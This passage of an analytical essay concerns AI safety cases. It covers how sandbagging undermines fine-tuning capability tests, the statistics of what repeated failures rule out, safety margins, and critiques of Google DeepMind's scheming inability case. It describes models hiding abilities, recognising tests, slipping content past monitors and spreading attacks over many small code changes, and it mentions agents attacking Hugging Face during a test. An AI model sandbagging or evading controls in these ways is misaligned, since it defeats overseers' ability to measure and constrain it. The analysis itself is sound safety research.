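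This breaks the logic of the fine-tuning test, which assumes that training on good examples would bring out the ability if the model had it. Here the evaluator would see failure before and after training whether the model couldn't learn for a month or could but was hiding it.

She couldn't check her method on a locked model either, because building one requires starting with a model that openly shows the ability. If month-long learning appears only as a by-product of shorter training, and the model conceals it, researchers have no such model to start from. Redwood Research makes this point too, and concludes that every stress test might fall short of the true ceiling.

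It is hard to say how much weight this argument deserves. Redwood Research offers it as a possibility and reports no experiment. A standard transformer has no recurrent state, so the argument applies most clearly to designs that few developers are known to use. An agent that keeps notes for a month learns in a loosely similar way, but people can read the notes. But neither half of the argument is far-fetched, since the route-finding models also worked at depths where direct training had failed.

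In that experiment, however, the models weren't sandbagging, so the researchers discovered the longer ability just by testing for it. Similarly, if a developer has good reason to think that its model isn't sandbagging, it can let the model work for a month and see whether it improves, without any training. If the model might be sandbagging, the developer may not be able to fall back on the argument that training would have removed the sandbagging on month-long learning, and has to show that sandbagging is unlikely in the first place.

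An evaluator can get some indirect evidence about month-long learning by testing shorter spans. She could fine-tune the model to learn over one day, then two, four and eight, and see whether the benefit of experience levels off. If it stops growing after two days despite good training, month-long learning looks less likely. But a model that could hide the ability at 30 days might also start hiding it after two, which would produce the same result.

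### What twenty failures rule out

Nobody can run many month-long tests, so even if a model does not deliberately underperform, a handful of failures rules out much less than it seems to.

Suppose the model fails all 20 of its attempts at a simulated hospital break-in. If its true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^20. The usual convention is to reject any value of *p* that would make the observed result less than 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05 gives

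*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

At a one-sided 95 percent confidence limit, 20 failures in a row rule out success rates above about 14 percent, but not lower ones. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all 20 attempts about 12 percent of the time. After only five failures, the same limit is 45 percent. A two-sided interval gives a slightly higher limit, about 16 or 17 percent for 20 failures, depending on the method.

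Attackers can also try more than once, and the pass@k formula gives their chance of succeeding at least once. The table shows the highest values consistent with a test in which the model never succeeded.

| Failures, with no success | One attempt | Ten attempts | A hundred attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20 | 14% | 78% | over 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

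Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over a whole deployment. For a deployment with a single attempt, a developer relying on testing alone would need about 3,000 trials without a success to show that the risk is that low. If each trial took a week, the total running time would be more than 57 years, though the developer could run many trials in parallel. The developer would need about 300,000 trials if attackers might make a hundred attempts.

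These limits are the worst case consistent with the evidence, and the true rate may be far lower. A real attacker may also get fewer attempts than the calculation includes, since the hospital could notice the first failure and fix the vulnerability. And if the model always fails for the same reason, such as not knowing how a certain kind of firewall works, trying again won't help.

But the calculation can also understate the model's ability. Twenty attempts at one simulated network aren't 20 independent tests of the ability to break into networks, because they might all fail on one obstacle that most hospitals don't have. Spreading the attempts over 20 different networks would be better, although the average could still hide a few easy targets. All of these limits depend on the model trying as hard in the test as it would in the attack, so they are meaningless if it was sandbagging.

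### How to set a safety margin

Because a run of failures on the full task is such weak evidence of inability, Clymer and colleagues advise developers to test the model on easier versions too. If the model also fails those, it is probably far from being able to do the dangerous task, and the difference in difficulty is the margin of safety. For the break-in, the easier versions could be finding one weak password, taking over one machine, and moving from that machine to a second. Success rates on these are high enough to measure with a reasonable number of trials.

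However, a model may still have a meaningful chance of completing a task much longer than its time horizon. METR's time-horizon curve gives a rough estimate of that chance. Suppose that the break-in would take a skilled person 40 hours, that the model's 50 percent time horizon is two hours, and that β, which sets how steeply success falls with task length, is 0.8. The odds of success are then (2 / 40)^0.8, so about 8 percent of attempts would succeed even though the task is 20 times as long as the model's horizon. For the rate to fall to 1 percent, the horizon would have to be about eight minutes.

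The developer also has to allow for improvements it didn't test. If better scaffolds might double the horizon and further training might triple it, the measured horizon must be under about 80 seconds for the real one to stay below eight minutes. Even GPT-4, which had a time horizon of three and a half minutes in 2023, would fail with these allowances, though it would pass without them.

The exact numbers are rough, but they do show why a margin has to be much wider than it first appears.

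The allowances should come from experiments. In the crafting game, adding a few middle-length tasks to the training data raised success on such tasks from under 1 percent to about half, so an allowance of two or three for further training could be far too small. Goemans and colleagues also rely on cautious thresholds where evidence is lacking. An attacker may have a better scaffold than any published, and a government may have private records of software flaws that would make excellent training data.

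The margin must also last for the whole deployment. A model may pick up new abilities from its work, and customers may fine-tune it on records of their own long projects. Clymer and colleagues recommend repeated testing, but this helps only if the developer can withdraw the model. If each test takes a month, the developer would learn of a new ability at least a month after it appeared.

### Google DeepMind's scheming case

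In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer didn't intend. According to the external review, the argument has two steps. The first is that to cause severe harm by scheming inside the company, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have basic situational awareness, which includes knowing how people monitor it and being able to use that knowledge. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of both, so it almost certainly couldn't cause such harm.

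The six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. They praised its clear structure and Google DeepMind's decision to publish it, but thought its conclusion was much stronger than the evidence supported. They gave real weight to two of the five stealth tests, in which the model had to cover its tracks or get forbidden content past a monitor. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests essentially tested whether the model noticed that a task was impossible without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the 11 as roughly three. They found moderate support for the claim that the model didn't show these abilities in the tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in deployment. They based these ratings on judgment and didn't publish probabilities because they considered them too subjective.

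Planning ability can affect the evidence for inability even when no one set out to measure it. One stealth test required the model to break rules strategically over a long task. The reviewers gave the model's failure little weight because weak planning or clumsy execution would have produced the same result as a lack of stealth. A developer could argue that weak planning would prevent the harm just as well, but the safety case would then depend on the model's planning staying weak, and a scaffold or a little training might improve it.

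Many objections remain open, several of which Google DeepMind raised itself. The model might have been sandbagging, and the published case neither rules this out nor uses any method to counter it. Later scaffolds might improve the scores. The human comparison results were few and noisy. The reviewers added that the tests mostly examined the model alone, while a deployed agent also has tools, memory and software that strings its actions together. Such an agent could act over a long horizon by learning about its surroundings over many sessions, or by combining steps that look harmless one at a time. Single-session tests would miss both.

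The reviewers also disputed the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after sending out over four million orders in 45 minutes. Neither failure required concealment. The CrowdStrike case is a good counterexample, although it was an accident and doesn't show how easily a model could cause one on purpose. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

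They judged the case by the standards for a high-stakes deployment decision, but couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one. The case is much stronger as exploratory research.

### Whether to keep the inability argument

Safety engineers disagree with developers, and with one another, about how much of this a company should have to prove. Redwood Research is fairly relaxed about the near term and thinks companies can use simplifying approximations, as long as these are "legible and well-motivated". For a long-horizon claim, this might mean publishing the lengths of the training tasks, the best success rate at each test length after fine-tuning, and the allowances used to set the margin, so that outsiders could dispute each figure. Redwood Research takes this view because it judged that models were not yet capable of targeted sandbagging, in which case prompting a model trained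 to be helpful would usually be enough.

Barrett and colleagues came to a less favourable conclusion in August 2026, when they tried to reuse Google DeepMind's argument for RobotCorp, an imaginary company that makes robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Its safety case has to show that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm includes a single death or a loss of more than $10 million, a far stricter standard than Google DeepMind's.

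They kept the inability argument as one of three supports, and then found a "strong case for removing" it. Among the open objections, they gave a high rating to the possibility that the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour, and to the possibility that tools and memory add stealth that the tested model lacked. The claims about stealth and situational awareness depended on the same kind of proxy test, so a flaw in the method could invalidate both. The other two supports, checks on the code before it enters the product and physical limits on the robots that no software can override, don't require the model to be incapable.

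This recommendation concerns one fictional company, and the alternative is also unproven. Barrett and colleagues had gathered no evidence for the new controls, and they changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund further work. They also point out that Google DeepMind's argument was really a control argument, because it relied on the company's own oversight of its models, which a customer who buys the model doesn't get. A true inability argument would be very useful to such customers, but Barrett and colleagues expect such arguments to stop working for the most capable models. They cite the stealth and situational awareness of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident also weakens Redwood Research's reason for relaxed standards, although attacking a company during a test is different from deliberately failing the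 test.

For a weak model with a wide margin, or a harm that clearly needs weeks of unaided work, the inability argument may still be the simplest one available. For a model near the frontier, a developer would be unwise to let a decision depend on it. Long-horizon planning still matters if the developer relies on a control argument instead, because that argument has to show that the model can't get around the controls. RobotCorp's plan assumes an adversary that can spread an attack over any number of code changes within three months. The proposed test of the relevant control uses attacks spread over two to five changes, so it would not show whether the model could plan and coordinate 50 small changes, each harmless by itself.
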